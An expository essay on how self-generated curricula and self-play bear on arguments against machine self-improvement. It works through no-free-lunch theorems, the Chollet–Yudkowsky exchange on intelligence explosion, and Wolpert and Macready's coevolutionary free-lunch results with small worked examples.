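# Fixed task distributions versus learners that generate their own curricula and goals

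## Tasks, curricula and measures of progress

A machine-learning program improves by attempting tasks and adjusting itself according to the results. Usually people assemble a set of tasks, such as photographs to label or exam questions to answer, and nothing the program does in training changes which tasks come next. Other programs make their own tasks. A chess program can play copies of itself, so its opponents get stronger whenever it does, and a language model can write programming exercises and then train on them.

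Several arguments that a program cannot keep improving itself assume that its tasks come from outside. The best known, the no-free-lunch theorems, average a learner's results over every possible problem. If a limit of this sort holds for a chess program that trains on a million positions its makers picked, it may not hold for a program that plays itself, since the proof may rely on the positions staying fixed. Finding out requires specifying what changes in the set-up when a learner makes its own problems, and defining "improvement" the same way in both cases.

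### The basic terms

A *task* is a situation plus a rule for scoring what the learner does in it. *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard definition from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Under this definition, a task consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another, a reward function and a distribution of starting states. The sum 7 + 5 is a simple example, with one state, many possible answers as the actions, and a reward of 1 for "12" and 0 for anything else.

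Because a task includes its reward function, "a new task" can mean either a new situation with the same criterion of success or a new criterion. A chess program that meets a new opponent has a new task, but the criterion is still checkmate. If the program starts trying to lose its pieces as fast as possible, the criterion has changed. A criterion of success that the learner sets for itself is a *self-chosen goal*, and whether progress towards one counts as improvement is a separate dispute.

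A *task distribution* is the set of tasks a learner encounters and the probability of each. It is a *fixed distribution* if the learner's behavior cannot change it. The *objective* is the quantity the learner is trained to increase, usually the average reward over the distribution.

A *curriculum* is an ordered sequence of training tasks, and a *self-generated curriculum* is one that the learner produces, or that another process produces in response to the learner. *TeachMyAgent* (2021), a benchmark for automatic curricula, treats this as a function from the system's record of its past attempts to a distribution of tasks for the next ones. *Self-play* is training in which copies or versions of a learner supply each other's opponents or tasks. It fits the same definition because, as Portelas and colleagues point out, an opponent is part of the task. In chess, for example, the same move from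 the same position can lead to a different next position against a strong opponent than against a weak one.

A *verifier* is whatever decides whether an answer is right, such as the rules of a game, a program that runs code, a proof checker or a vote. A *closed loop* is a training process that receives no outside data or verdicts after it starts. Usage of both terms varies. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves "verifier" for checkers with a guarantee of soundness and calls other checkers "judges". It also calls a loop closed when no human reviews the changes, which is a weaker condition because outside data can still enter.

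*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) defines self-improvement for an agent in a closed system, where an outside observer assesses the agent's performance. The process counts as self-improvement if the agent's outputs affect what it later learns from and its performance, as the observer measures it, keeps rising. Without feedback to direct the changes, Schaul considers the process only self-modification.

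### Scores on fixed and on self-made tasks

Write θ for the learner as it stands (for a neural network, the list of its adjustable numbers) and s(θ, T) for its expected score on task T, from 0 to 1. If D(T) is the probability of meeting T, the learner's performance on the distribution D is

J(θ, D) = Σ D(T) · s(θ, T),

with the sum running over all tasks. When D is fixed, J can rise only because the learner does better on the tasks in it, and it can rise only so far. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of checkers, for which researchers have worked out perfect play. A program that already plays perfectly has nothing left to gain there, however clever its successor.

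The choice of D also determines which of two programs is better. Yampolskiy asks how to compare a program that is stronger at chess with one that is stronger at poker. To compute J, someone has to choose how much weight each game gets. If one program scores 0.9 at chess and 0.5 at poker and the other does the reverse, the program that is better at the more frequent game in D has the higher J.

Suppose instead that the learner shapes its own tasks. The distribution at step t becomes D(θₜ), and the learner's score on its own tasks is

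J(θₜ, D(θₜ)).

The learner appears twice in this expression, so the score can move for two reasons. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, work out the same situation for predictions that alter what they predict: a service announces that a road is clear, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up. They split the result of releasing a new model into *learning*, which means doing well on the data as they stood, and *steering*, which means moving the data to where a good result is easier to get. For a learner that goes from θₜ to θₜ₊₁, with Dₜ short for D(θₜ), the split looks like this:

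change in score = [J(θₜ₊₁, Dₜ) − J(θₜ, Dₜ)] + [J(θₜ₊₁, Dₜ₊₁) − J(θₜ₊₁, Dₜ)].

The left-hand bracket measures learning by changing the learner on the old tasks, and the right-hand bracket measures steering by changing the tasks for the new learner.

Researchers on automatic curricula mostly use one distribution of tasks for training and another for measuring progress. Portelas and colleagues define the problem as adapting the training tasks to the learner's history so as to maximise performance on a separate set of target tasks after a given number of training steps. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) notes that these methods assume somebody knows the target distribution beforehand.

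A theorem about "the task distribution" may concern the training tasks or the target tasks. If it limits the score that any learner can reach on the target tasks, changing the curriculum cannot raise that limit. If it assumes that training tasks are chosen independently of the learner, the theorem does not cover self-generated curricula, and the limit would need a separate proof for them.

### Who sets the tasks, who marks them, who measures progress

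The source of tasks, the verifier and the measure of progress in a learning system can each be fixed from outside or made by the learner. They vary independently, so readers can infer little about any of them from the label "self-improving" alone. An *external measure* is a test of progress that the learner neither writes nor influences.

Schaul's paper describes an imaginary mathematician agent that starts with a given collection of theorems and conjectures and adds lemmas of its own to a second collection. A proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows, checks its work. The agent earns a point for each new verified proof of a statement in the given collection. An outside observer cares only whether the system has found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was an open problem when Schaul wrote. In this example, the tasks are partly self-made, the verifier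 is fixed, and the measure of progress is external. The points that drive the learning are an imperfect proxy for what the observer wants, since an agent could collect them by finding more proofs of easy theorems.

Schaul argues that, given enough computing power, such a system needs two things to succeed: feedback that stays aligned with the observer's measure, and experience that covers enough of what the observer cares about. In the three-part description, the first is a requirement on the verifier and the second on the source of tasks. For example, an agent with a flawless proof checker will not prove the Riemann hypothesis if it never sets itself the lemmas that lead to it.

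The verifier and the measure of progress are easiest to confuse when the verifier is improving. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents that write code, papers or proofs evolve alongside the agents that grade their work. The search runs in epochs, and a single frozen grader marks all the work in each one. If a challenger scores better against a fixed set of trusted labels at the end of an epoch, it replaces the grader. The system then erases every mark that depended on the old grader, because 70% from a lenient grader is not comparable to 70% from a strict one.

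The coding agents' programs must pass fixed tests, so their scores remain comparable across epochs. The paper-writing agents have no fixed tests, so the system can pick the best writer within an epoch but cannot rank writers across epochs. Iacob and colleagues therefore sent the winners' papers to a fixed panel of AI reviewers, which accepted 40.5% of the papers from the co-evolved writers and 21.8% from the baseline. The panel provides a common measure, but because its reviewers are models, its acceptance rates don't establish whether the papers are better science.

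In another of their experiments, the tasks change while the measure stays the same. Agents design reward functions for a four-legged robot that is learning to walk, and after a first epoch the system places larger and larger obstacles in the robot's path. The final test is jumping, which is not used in the search. With the obstacles, the designs scored 0.365 on average and all five runs produced a robot that jumped. Without them, the average was 0.306 and three of five runs did. Five runs per condition is a small sample, but both conditions used the same test, so the gap is evidence about the curriculum's effect.

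### Two learners that set their own sums

Suppose two learners are equally good at addition. Each gets all of the one-digit sums right, half of the two-digit sums, and none of the longer ones. Each learner chooses its own sums, and a calculator marks the answers, so the verifier is fixed and reliable.

Learner A sets itself sums that it solves half of the time. It starts with two-digit sums and moves to three digits, then four, and eventually ten as it gets better, so its score stays at 50%. Learner B also starts with two-digit sums and a score of 50%, but it mixes in more and more one-digit sums until it sets nothing else. Its score rises to 100% without it learning anything.

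Then both learners take the same outside test, which has equal numbers of random sums of each length from one digit to ten. Before training, each learner scores 15%, because it solves all the one-digit sums and half the two-digit sums. After training, learner A scores 95%, provided it has not forgotten the shorter sums, while learner B still scores 15%.

| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on its own sums | 50% → 50% | 50% → 100% |
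| Part due to learning | +50 points | 0 |
| Part due to steering | −50 points | +50 points |
| Score on the outside test | 15% → 95% | 15% → 15% |

It is risky to measure learner A's progress by the length of its sums instead of by an outside test. The sum 1,000,000,000 + 1,000,000,000 has ten-digit numbers but is hardly harder than 1 + 1, so a learner could keep its score at 50% on ever longer sums by making half of them trivial and the rest far too hard. The outside test would reveal this, but its results depend on which sums it includes. On a test of only one-digit sums, both learners would score 100% before and after, so the test would not detect learner A's progress.

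In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network on 2 million correctly answered sums of up to 16 digits, with the numbers written last digit first. In each later round, the network answered 50,000 new sums, one digit longer than before, and then trained on its own answers as though they were correct. Answers used this way are called *pseudo-labels*. The network went on to add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

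The researchers set the difficulty in this experiment and the network in effect graded its own work, but the measure of progress was external. An answer counted only if every digit matched the true sum. The result depends on this measure, because a network scored on agreement with its own earlier answers could have done well while getting the arithmetic wrong. Errors did build up from round to round on multiplication and on finding paths through mazes, where the same procedure failed until Lee and colleagues filtered the answers by length and by majority vote.

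Games routinely produce a flat score like learner A's, because two equally matched copies of a program each win about half of their games, whether both are beginners or both are champions. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), a study of robots evolving as predators and prey, distinguishes *local* progress (against current opponents), *historical* progress (against opponents from earlier generations) and *global* progress (against all possible opponents). A population can make local progress indefinitely without making global progress, as in rock, paper, scissors, where each new strategy beats the last and old strategies keep returning. To estimate global progress, experimenters test the population against opponents from independent runs. These opponents serve the same purpose as the outside test for sums, though no sample covers every possible opponent. All four training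 methods in the study made global progress in the long run, with different amounts of backsliding.

### Good's argument

The same questions arise for machines that design machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The process is now known as *recursive self-improvement*, though Yampolskiy reserves that term for systems that also get better at improving themselves.

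Yampolskiy contrasts recursive self-improvement with a program that speeds up other programs and is then run on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. The task and the measure stay the same throughout. Good's machines face a different design problem in each generation, because the machine to improve on is new, so a limit for a fixed task distribution does not obviously apply to them.

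But Good's argument also depends on the word "better", which he gave no test for. If each machine both designs its successor and chooses how to test it, scores can rise from one generation to the next without any gain in ability, as with learner B. An outside test avoids this problem, but someone has to be able to write it, and Yampolskiy listed testing for intelligence above the tester's own level as an unsolved problem.

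*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) raises a different objection. Even if every machine can improve on the last, an intelligence explosion requires the gains to keep accelerating, and Thorstad argues that good ideas usually get harder to find. His example is computer chips, which improved steadily between 1971 and 2014 while the productivity of the research behind them fell eighteenfold. Economists could detect that fall because chips have a stable measure of progress. The measure for machines that redesign themselves has not been settled. Chen and colleagues distinguish systems that improve against a fixed, external standard from systems that also rewrite the standard. Good did not specify which kind he meant, and nearly all the work Chen and colleagues surveyed is on the first kind.

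## No-free-lunch theorems as an argument against general self-improvement

I. J. Good gave no test for "better", and any test that people write will suit some machines more than others. Averaging performance over every possible problem seems to avoid this difficulty, since it treats all problems equally, but the no-free-lunch theorems show that every algorithm has the same average. On this measure, a program that rewrites itself only replaces one algorithm with an equally good one.

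Yampolskiy makes the weaker argument, without using the theorems, that general-purpose software may get worse in one area when it gets better in another, so it is hard to call the new version an improvement. The theorems imply that it must get worse in another area, but only under assumptions about which problems come up and how often.

### The theorem for search

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied programs that search for good solutions. Each task is a function f that gives every point in a finite set X a value from a finite set Y. For example, the points might be delivery routes and the values their lengths. The program can find out a point's value only by querying that point. There are |Y|^|X| possible functions, where |X| and |Y| are the sizes of the two sets.

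A search algorithm is a rule that uses the points queried so far, and their values, to pick a point it has not yet queried. Many real programs revisit points, but Wolpert and Macready count only the distinct ones, so the definition covers most common methods. After m queries the algorithm has seen a sequence of m values, and its performance can be any function of that sequence, such as the best value so far.

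Write P(y | f, m, a) for the probability that algorithm a, after m queries to f, has seen the value sequence y. The theorem states that for any two algorithms a and b, and for every m and y,

Σ P(y | f, m, a) = Σ P(y | f, m, b),

with both sums running over all possible functions f. A deterministic algorithm either sees y on a given function or doesn't, so for such an algorithm the sum simply counts the functions on which it sees y. If every value sequence turns up equally often for a and for b, then so does every level of performance.

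### A case with eight functions

There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of three points, A, B and C. The string 010 stands for the function with 0 at A, 1 at B and 0 at C.

Two searches make two queries each. The plain search queries A and then B, whatever it finds at A. The adaptive search queries C first, then A if it found a 0 or B if it found a 1.

| Values seen, in order | Functions, plain search | Functions, adaptive search |
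|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000, 001 | 000, 010 |
| 0, 1 | 010, 011 | 100, 110 |
| 1, 0 | 100, 101 | 001, 101 |
| 1, 1 | 110, 111 | 011, 111 |

Each search produces each value sequence on exactly two of the eight functions, as does any other search. A search must choose its first point before it has any values to use, so a given sequence fixes the function's value at that point. That value determines the next point, and the sequence fixes the value there too. The value at the remaining point can be 0 or 1, so two functions match the sequence. With more points and values, the same count gives |Y|^(|X| − m) functions for every sequence. A search that makes random choices is a mixture of deterministic ones, so it has the same average.

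If the aim is to find a 1 within two queries, both searches succeed on six of the eight functions. The plain search finds the 1 in 010 but misses the one in 001, and the adaptive search does the reverse. All 12 deterministic searches of this kind (three choices of first point, then two choices of second point after a 0 and two after a 1) have the same success rate.

Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that a program that looks for low values by moving uphill does as well, averaged over all functions, as one that moves downhill. Their shared average is also poor. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the expected number of queries before a search hits one of n good points as (|X| + 1)/(n + 1), where |X| is the total number of points. With a million points and one good one, every algorithm needs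 about half a million queries on average.

### The theorem for learning from examples

The result for search followed an earlier one for supervised learning, in which a program receives inputs with their correct outputs and then predicts the outputs for other inputs. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, tested learners only on inputs missing from their training examples, so memorizing earned no credit. If error is the share of wrong answers and every function from inputs to outputs counts equally, all learners have the same expected error on those inputs.

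The eight functions also show this. Suppose a learner has seen that A and B both have the value 1. Only 110 and 111 are still possible, so either guess about C is right for one and wrong for the other. Letting the learner pick its own examples makes no difference. If it had asked about A and C instead, it would have had to guess the value at B.

Wolpert's best-known illustration compares two ways of choosing between learning methods. *Cross-validation* tests several methods on examples held back from training and keeps the one with the fewest errors, while "anti-cross-validation" keeps the one with the most. Averaged uniformly over all possible problems, the two perform equally well.

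A program that builds several candidate successors, tests them and installs the best scorer is applying something like cross-validation to itself. If the uniform average over all possible problems were the right measure, the program could install the worst scorer and do equally well. In his 2020 chapter, Wolpert explains that the extra layer of selection makes no difference because, with the list of candidates fixed, the whole procedure of testing, choosing and training is one rule that turns data into a guess, and is therefore itself a learning algorithm.

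### What the theorems assume

In the search theorem, f is set before the first query and the algorithm cannot change it, so the task distribution is fixed. Wolpert and Macready relaxed this a little in a second theorem, in which the function changes after every query. Averaged over all the ways the function could change, all algorithms again perform equally well from the second query onward. The rule for the change depends only on the current function and the step number, so the search cannot influence it. The rule must also never turn two different functions into the same one. Without that condition, Wolpert and Macready note, the changes could move the functions into a region where some algorithms do better than others.

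The no-free-lunch theorems treat all functions as equally likely, and on average every search then performs equally well. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley (2001) showed that the same holds for a smaller set of equally likely functions exactly when the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling any member's values among the points gives a function in the set. The set {100, 010, 001}, where each string lists a function's values at points A, B and C, is closed, and every search needs two queries on average to find the 1. Without 001, a search that tries A, B and C in that order averages 1.5 queries, while one that tries C, A and B averages 2.5.

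Closed sets are rare. By Igel and Toussaint's formula, only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of three-point functions are closed, and only 31 of 65,535 for four-point functions. Igel and Toussaint also extended the condition to unequal weights, showing that algorithms tie exactly when functions that are reshufflings of one another have the same probability. For example, algorithms can still tie if 000 is far more likely than any other function, but not if 100 is more likely than 010. Real problems usually fail this condition. Changing one stop on a delivery route tends to change its length only a little, and randomly reshuffling the route lengths would destroy that pattern. In *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, Sroka (2026) starts from the same condition and asks when the equal average stops reflecting benchmark results.

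The no-free-lunch theorems measure performance only by the function values an algorithm samples, and ignore computing time. Yampolskiy's program that speeds up its own code would score the same after the change, because it would sample the same values in the same order, although most people would call the faster version an improvement.

### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, used the no-free-lunch theorem in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* to argue against the idea of a "seed AI", a program slightly better than humans at solving problems in general that would start the intelligence explosion Good described. Chollet held that there is no such thing as general intelligence because, by the theorem, "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems". He concluded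 that intelligence makes sense only relative to a specific problem. He added that the intelligent systems we know of are all specialized: a Go program in Go, an octopus in being an octopus, a human in being human. On this view, a machine can get better at some kind of problem, but it can't become arbitrarily intelligent regardless of its situation.

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that no program does well in every possible environment. He objects that the actual world is not a random draw from all possible environments.

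His main example is predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads on the next flip at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). Three flips have eight possible sequences, the same eight strings as before, with 1 for heads. Someone who considers them all equally likely gives each a probability of 1/8, and after two heads still expects heads with probability 1/2. Laplace's rule gives 111 a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, 000 the same, and each of the other six 1/12. The increase for two sequences is offset by the decrease for the other six, as the theorem requires.

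That trade is a good one if many of the coins are biased, because the rule then does better than a constant guess of one half, without needing the direction of the bias in advance. If all the coins are fair, it does slightly worse. Someone who starts out believing that all sequences are equally likely will still give heads a probability of one half after a thousand heads in a row.

Yudkowsky gives "general" a meaning that is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. One predictor is more general than another, in a sense that matters in practice, if it handles a wider range of the environments that our world is likely to contain. A rule that always predicts heads with probability 0.73 does well with one kind of coin. Laplace's rule is more general because it soon does almost as well with that coin and also copes with coins of any other bias. A human is more general still, and can also spot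 a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. Humans can walk on the Moon, even though they did not evolve there, because it has enough in common with the Earth for past experience to guide them.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem a trivial statement about random instances of a problem. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, argues that a general AI has to work in only one universe, which is also Yudkowsky's reply.

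I think Yudkowsky's reply shows that "there is no general intelligence" does not follow from the theorem. He does not claim that his reply proves an intelligence explosion is possible, and Chollet also argues from bottlenecks in research, which are unrelated to the theorem.

### How much structure, and of what kind

Even if we know the world is not uniform, we still don't know which algorithm to use, because structure helps only if the algorithm matches it. Wolpert proves that the algorithms also tie when their performance is averaged across all probability distributions over functions, instead of across the functions themselves. In the three-point case, for example, suppose one of 100, 010 and 001 never occurs, but nobody knows which. The distribution is not uniform, but there is still no reason to start at A rather than C.

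A learner can pick up the structure by observation, as Laplace's rule does, but only if the future resembles the past, which Wolpert also counts as an assumption about the distribution. He remarks that nobody disputes this assumption in practice, since scientists everywhere judge theories by how well they predict new data. Human researchers depend on it as much as any machine would, so if the theorem ruled out self-improving machines, it would also rule out scientific progress.

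Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) trace the problem to how the theorems model a learner. The theorems treat a learning algorithm as purely data-driven, so it maps data to predictions, and any bias is built into the algorithm and needs justification. Many standard algorithms also take a model as input, which represents assumptions about the application. Such an algorithm can be justified relative to the model, even though no model is right for every problem.

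In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tried to describe the structure of real data using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. A string of a thousand zeros has a very short program, but almost no string of a thousand random bits has a program much shorter than itself. The chance that a random string can be shortened by 20 bits or more is at most 1 in 524,288.

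From this they derive a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Take n examples with labels drawn at random from C classes. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) · (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log(1/δ) + c).

Here CE(p) is the classifier's cross-entropy, an error score that falls as the classifier gives more probability to the correct labels. Random guessing scores ln C. K(p) is the length of the shortest program for the classifier, and c is a small constant. The inequality means that a classifier can beat guessing on random labels only by storing them. A million-bit program can reduce the total cross-entropy on a billion labels by at most about a million bits, or a thousandth of a bit per label.

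Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of several real datasets far below the length that random labels would need. They also arranged tables of data, such as airline delays, into small images and trained a network designed for photographs on them. The network still predicted well, although the tables lack the spatial patterns such networks exploit. The language model GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probability to number sequences that took longer formulas to generate. They explain these results by arguing that real data tend to be simple and that neural networks are biased toward simple solutions, which lets one kind of learner do well in many areas. They conclude that people should not use the theorems to argue against automating science.

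Simplicity alone, however, does not give one search an advantage over another. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley, as quoted on the reference site *No Free Lunch Theorems*, found that their result holds whether or not the set of functions is compressible. For example, the functions on a million points that have a single 1 each have a short description, because about 20 bits can specify the position of the 1. But the set of all such functions is closed under permutation, so no search beats any other across it. A learner gets its advantage from some arrangements of the same values being more likely than others. Wolpert had also objected, in response to earlier work, that favoring short programs assumes a particular distribution. It does, but Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence for that assumption, at least for the kinds of data that people collect.

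### Whether self-made tasks help

The theorem's conclusion doesn't apply to the learners in these replies, even though they don't invent any tasks. Laplace's rule uses the flips it is given, and the networks trained on datasets that other people had assembled. The conclusion does apply to these learners under the uniform average, which leaves the question of whether a learner that makes its own tasks could avoid it there.

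Suppose one part of a program writes practice problems and another part trains on them, and people then judge the program on problems from elsewhere. Together, the two parts are one search algorithm, which receives the values of the points it has queried and returns the next point to query. Wolpert treats a scientist and a list of candidate methods this way, and Goldblum and colleagues treat a person who picks a model, together with the model, as a single "meta-learner". The practice is computation between queries, and the theorem holds however much of it there is.

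Even if the program in the eight-function case practices for a year on problems it invents, it must still query one point and then another, so it ends up with one of the 12 searches or a random mixture of them. Each of the 12 finds a 1 on six of the eight functions. In the notation used for the two learners that set their own sums, J(θ, D) is therefore the same for every θ when D is uniform. The learning term is zero, so any rise in the program's score on its own problems comes entirely from steering.

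The program could instead practice on parts of the outside problem by querying some of its points, but those queries count towards m and don't help with the remaining points. English (1996), in *Evaluation of Evolutionary and Genetic Optimizers*, compares the points to identical roulette wheels, where the numbers that come up on some wheels don't change the odds on the others. English first described this as a "conservation of information", as if an optimizer had information about its problems built in, but he withdrew that description in a later preface. He now argues that an optimizer has a bias towards certain points and that this bias needs a justification from outside. The same applies to a bias that a program acquires by practicing on its own problems.

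Practicing on other external problems doesn't help either if each is drawn independently and uniformly. Wolpert imagines two professors who design search algorithms, one of whom has done better on most problems so far. Under the uniform average, her record is no reason to expect her to do better on problems neither has seen.

A structured distribution changes the results for both kinds of learner. The table gives the average number of queries needed to find the 1 in the three-point case.

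| Outside problems, equally likely | Learner trained on a fixed sample of them | Learner trained on problems it made up |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 010 and 001 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 and 010 only | 1.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 |

In the bottom row, the learner with the fixed sample learns that the 1 is never at C and leaves C until last. The learner with made-up problems does as well if its problems happen to have the same pattern. If they have taught it to start at C, it does worse than random search, which averages 2. Making up problems gives it no information about where the 1 is in the outside problems, which is an instance of the data-processing inequality from information theory.

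The argument against general self-improvement depends on weighting all tasks equally, whether or not the tasks are fixed. Under equal weights, a learner gains nothing by making its own tasks. If the weights are suitably unequal, even a learner with fixed tasks can improve. Wolpert and Macready's theorem on changing functions is consistent with this, since algorithms still perform equally well on average when the functions change, as long as the changes don't favor some functions over others.

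Self-made tasks can still be useful for reasons the theorem leaves out. Wolpert and Macready note that people may have a complete description of a function and still not know where its best points are. The rules of chess, for example, determine which moves win, but working that out takes far too much computation. A program that has the rules can generate legal positions and practice on them, which makes its practice relevant to the games it will play. The theorem does not cover this gain because the program faces one known game instead of a problem drawn uniformly at random, and because the theorem does not account for computing time.

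The tie between algorithms can also fail in self-play. It requires that performance depend only on the values seen, whereas a player's strength depends on replies from opponents it may never have met. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021) lists co-evolutionary optimization, the family that includes self-play, among the exceptions to the theorems.

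## The 2005 proof that no-free-lunch fails for self-play

In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), Wolpert and Macready proved that self-play is an exception to their no-free-lunch theorem. Some ways of training a player produce better players than others do, even when results are averaged over every possible game. Wolpert and Macready call this difference a "free lunch" because it requires no knowledge of which game the player will face.

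In their model, a program plays a series of training games, controlling both sides. It then picks one strategy, the *champion*, to play an opponent the program does not control. A strategy can be a complete checkers program, but it is simpler to call the champion a *move* and the opponent's strategy a *reply*. A *payoff function* f gives the champion's payoff for each move-reply pair. Each training game reveals the payoff for one pair, and the program never repeats a pair.

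The champion's score is its payoff against the reply that hurts it most. If x is the champion's move and y runs over all the replies, the score is

g(x) = min f(x, y).

A champion that did well in every training game can still do badly against a reply it never faced in training. Two payoff functions that agree on all the training games can therefore give the same champion different scores. The proof of the 1997 theorem works only if the record of the search determines the score, so it does not cover self-play.

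A gap in the proof does not make the conclusion false. For that, Wolpert and Macready needed two training procedures with different averages.

### Sixteen payoff functions

The 2005 paper's smallest example has two moves, two replies to each move, and payoffs of 1/2 or 1. With four move-reply pairs, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible payoff functions. A move guarantees a payoff of 1 only if it earns 1 against both replies, which each move does in a quarter of the functions.

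| Worst-case payoff of move 1 | Worst-case payoff of move 2 | Number of functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 9 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the program plays two training games, both with reply 2. Move 1 earns 1/2 and move 2 earns 1. Four of the 16 functions fit this record, because the payoffs against reply 1 are still unknown. The worst case for move 1 is 1/2 in all four. The worst case for move 2 is 1/2 in two of them and 1 in the other two, so its average is 3/4. A program therefore does better on average if it picks move 2 as its champion.

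Repeating this calculation for every possible record gives the averages over all 16 functions. The table also includes a program that plays move 1 in both training games. It keeps move 1 if that move earns 1 both times, and otherwise switches to move 2.

| Training games | Choice of champion | Functions where the champion guarantees 1 | Average worst-case payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either move | 4 | 0.625 |
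| One reply to each move | Move that did worse | 2 | 0.563 |
| One reply to each move | Move that did better | 6 | 0.688 |
| Both replies to move 1 | Best choice given the record | 7 | 0.719 |

The second and third rows do differ, but such a difference is easy to produce. Service (2008), in *Co-optimization*, points out that rules for choosing a champion will always differ in this way, since a program could see every payoff and still pick a bad move. The difference between the last two rows is more interesting. Both programs choose their champions as well as their records allow, so the difference comes from which training games they played. The program that tests move 1 fully gets a guaranteed payoff of 1 in all seven functions where such a guarantee exists.

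### Testing one move fully or every move once

Wolpert and Macready also worked out a general case with l moves and l replies to each, where payoffs can be anything between 0 and 1. The program gets l training games, enough to test one move against every reply or every move against one reply. It then picks the move with the highest expected worst-case payoff, given the results of those games.

The baseline is the average score of a program that picks a move without any training. This score is 1/(l + 1), the expected value of the lowest of l random numbers between 0 and 1.

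If the program tests one move against every reply, it knows that move's worst case exactly. It keeps the move if the worst case is above 1/(l + 1). If not, it picks an untested move, which has an expected worst case of 1/(l + 1). The chance that all l payoffs are above the baseline is (l/(l + 1))ˡ, and when they are, the lowest of them exceeds the baseline by l/(l + 1)² on average. Multiplying these and adding the baseline gives an average score of

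(1/(l + 1)) · [1 + (l/(l + 1))ˡ⁺¹].

As l grows, the part in square brackets approaches 1 + 1/e, or about 1.37, so with many replies, fully testing one move beats the baseline by up to 37%.

If the program instead tests every move once, it picks the move with the highest payoff. That payoff is usually close to 1 when there are many moves, but the program has ruled out only one bad reply to that move. Any of the other l − 1 replies, which it hasn't tested, could still be bad. The program's average score is B(l + 1, l) + 1/l − B(l, l), where B is the beta function. The two B terms are tiny for large l, which leaves about 1/l.

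| Replies (l) | No training | Every move tested once | One move tested fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.432 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.100 | 0.123 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | 0.0135 |

Full testing has the higher average for every l, but it does worse on some payoff functions, for example because the program chooses a move that is only slightly above the baseline. From ten million random samples for each l, Wolpert and Macready estimated that full testing does at least as well on roughly 62% to 74% of functions, depending on l. Their introduction describes some self-play algorithms as superior "for all problems". That is true of the 16-function example in the sense that full testing never does worse there, but in the general case it is better only on average.

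A program can also save training games by dropping moves early. Once it knows that one move guarantees 0.3, it can drop any other move that earns less than 0.3 against even one reply, because that move's worst case must also be below 0.3. Ewert and Marks (2017), in *Conservation of Information in Coevolutionary Searches*, illustrate this with eight insecticides that must each kill nine kinds of pest to pass. A laboratory that stops testing an insecticide at its first failure needs 22 of the 72 possible tests to grade all eight.

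Judging a champion by its worst case assumes that its opponent always finds the most damaging reply. Wolpert and Macready relaxed this assumption by letting the opponent know only a fraction of the payoffs. In the two-game record above, the expected scores rise from 1/2 and 3/4 to 5/8 and 7/8 when the opponent knows one payoff in four. Move 2's expected score is still 1/4 higher, so at least in this example the free lunch does not depend on a perfect opponent.

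### Biological evolution has no champion

Wolpert and Macready found that the original theorem still holds for species that evolve together, because biological evolution does not train a champion for a later contest. It holds even though these species, like the players in self-play, change in response to each other.

In the paper's model of biology, each lineage has a strategy and a share of the total population. The function f represents the laws of nature. It takes the current strategies and shares and gives the probabilities of the new shares. The search algorithm covers everything that changes the strategies, such as mutation and the mixing of parents' genes. Biologists usually want to know how the population shares changed over time, and the record of the process contains those changes, so the measure doesn't depend on what f would have given for other strategies and shares.

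The theorem also requires that the process never repeat exactly the same combination of strategies and shares, which Wolpert and Macready consider a reasonable approximation for real populations. Under these conditions, every scheme of mutation and inheritance performs equally well when averaged over all possible functions f. Most of those functions look nothing like the laws of our world, so the result has the same weakness as Chollet's argument about general intelligence.

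Whether the theorem holds for an evolving population depends on how people judge the outcome. Suppose engineers use coevolution to design an optical sensor and have a formula for the quality of a design. The formula doesn't depend on f, so the theorem holds. If they instead want an organism that will survive a major change to its ecosystem, the years after the change act as the contest against an unknown opponent. The organism's success then depends on parts of f that the search may not have sampled, so the theorem may fail.

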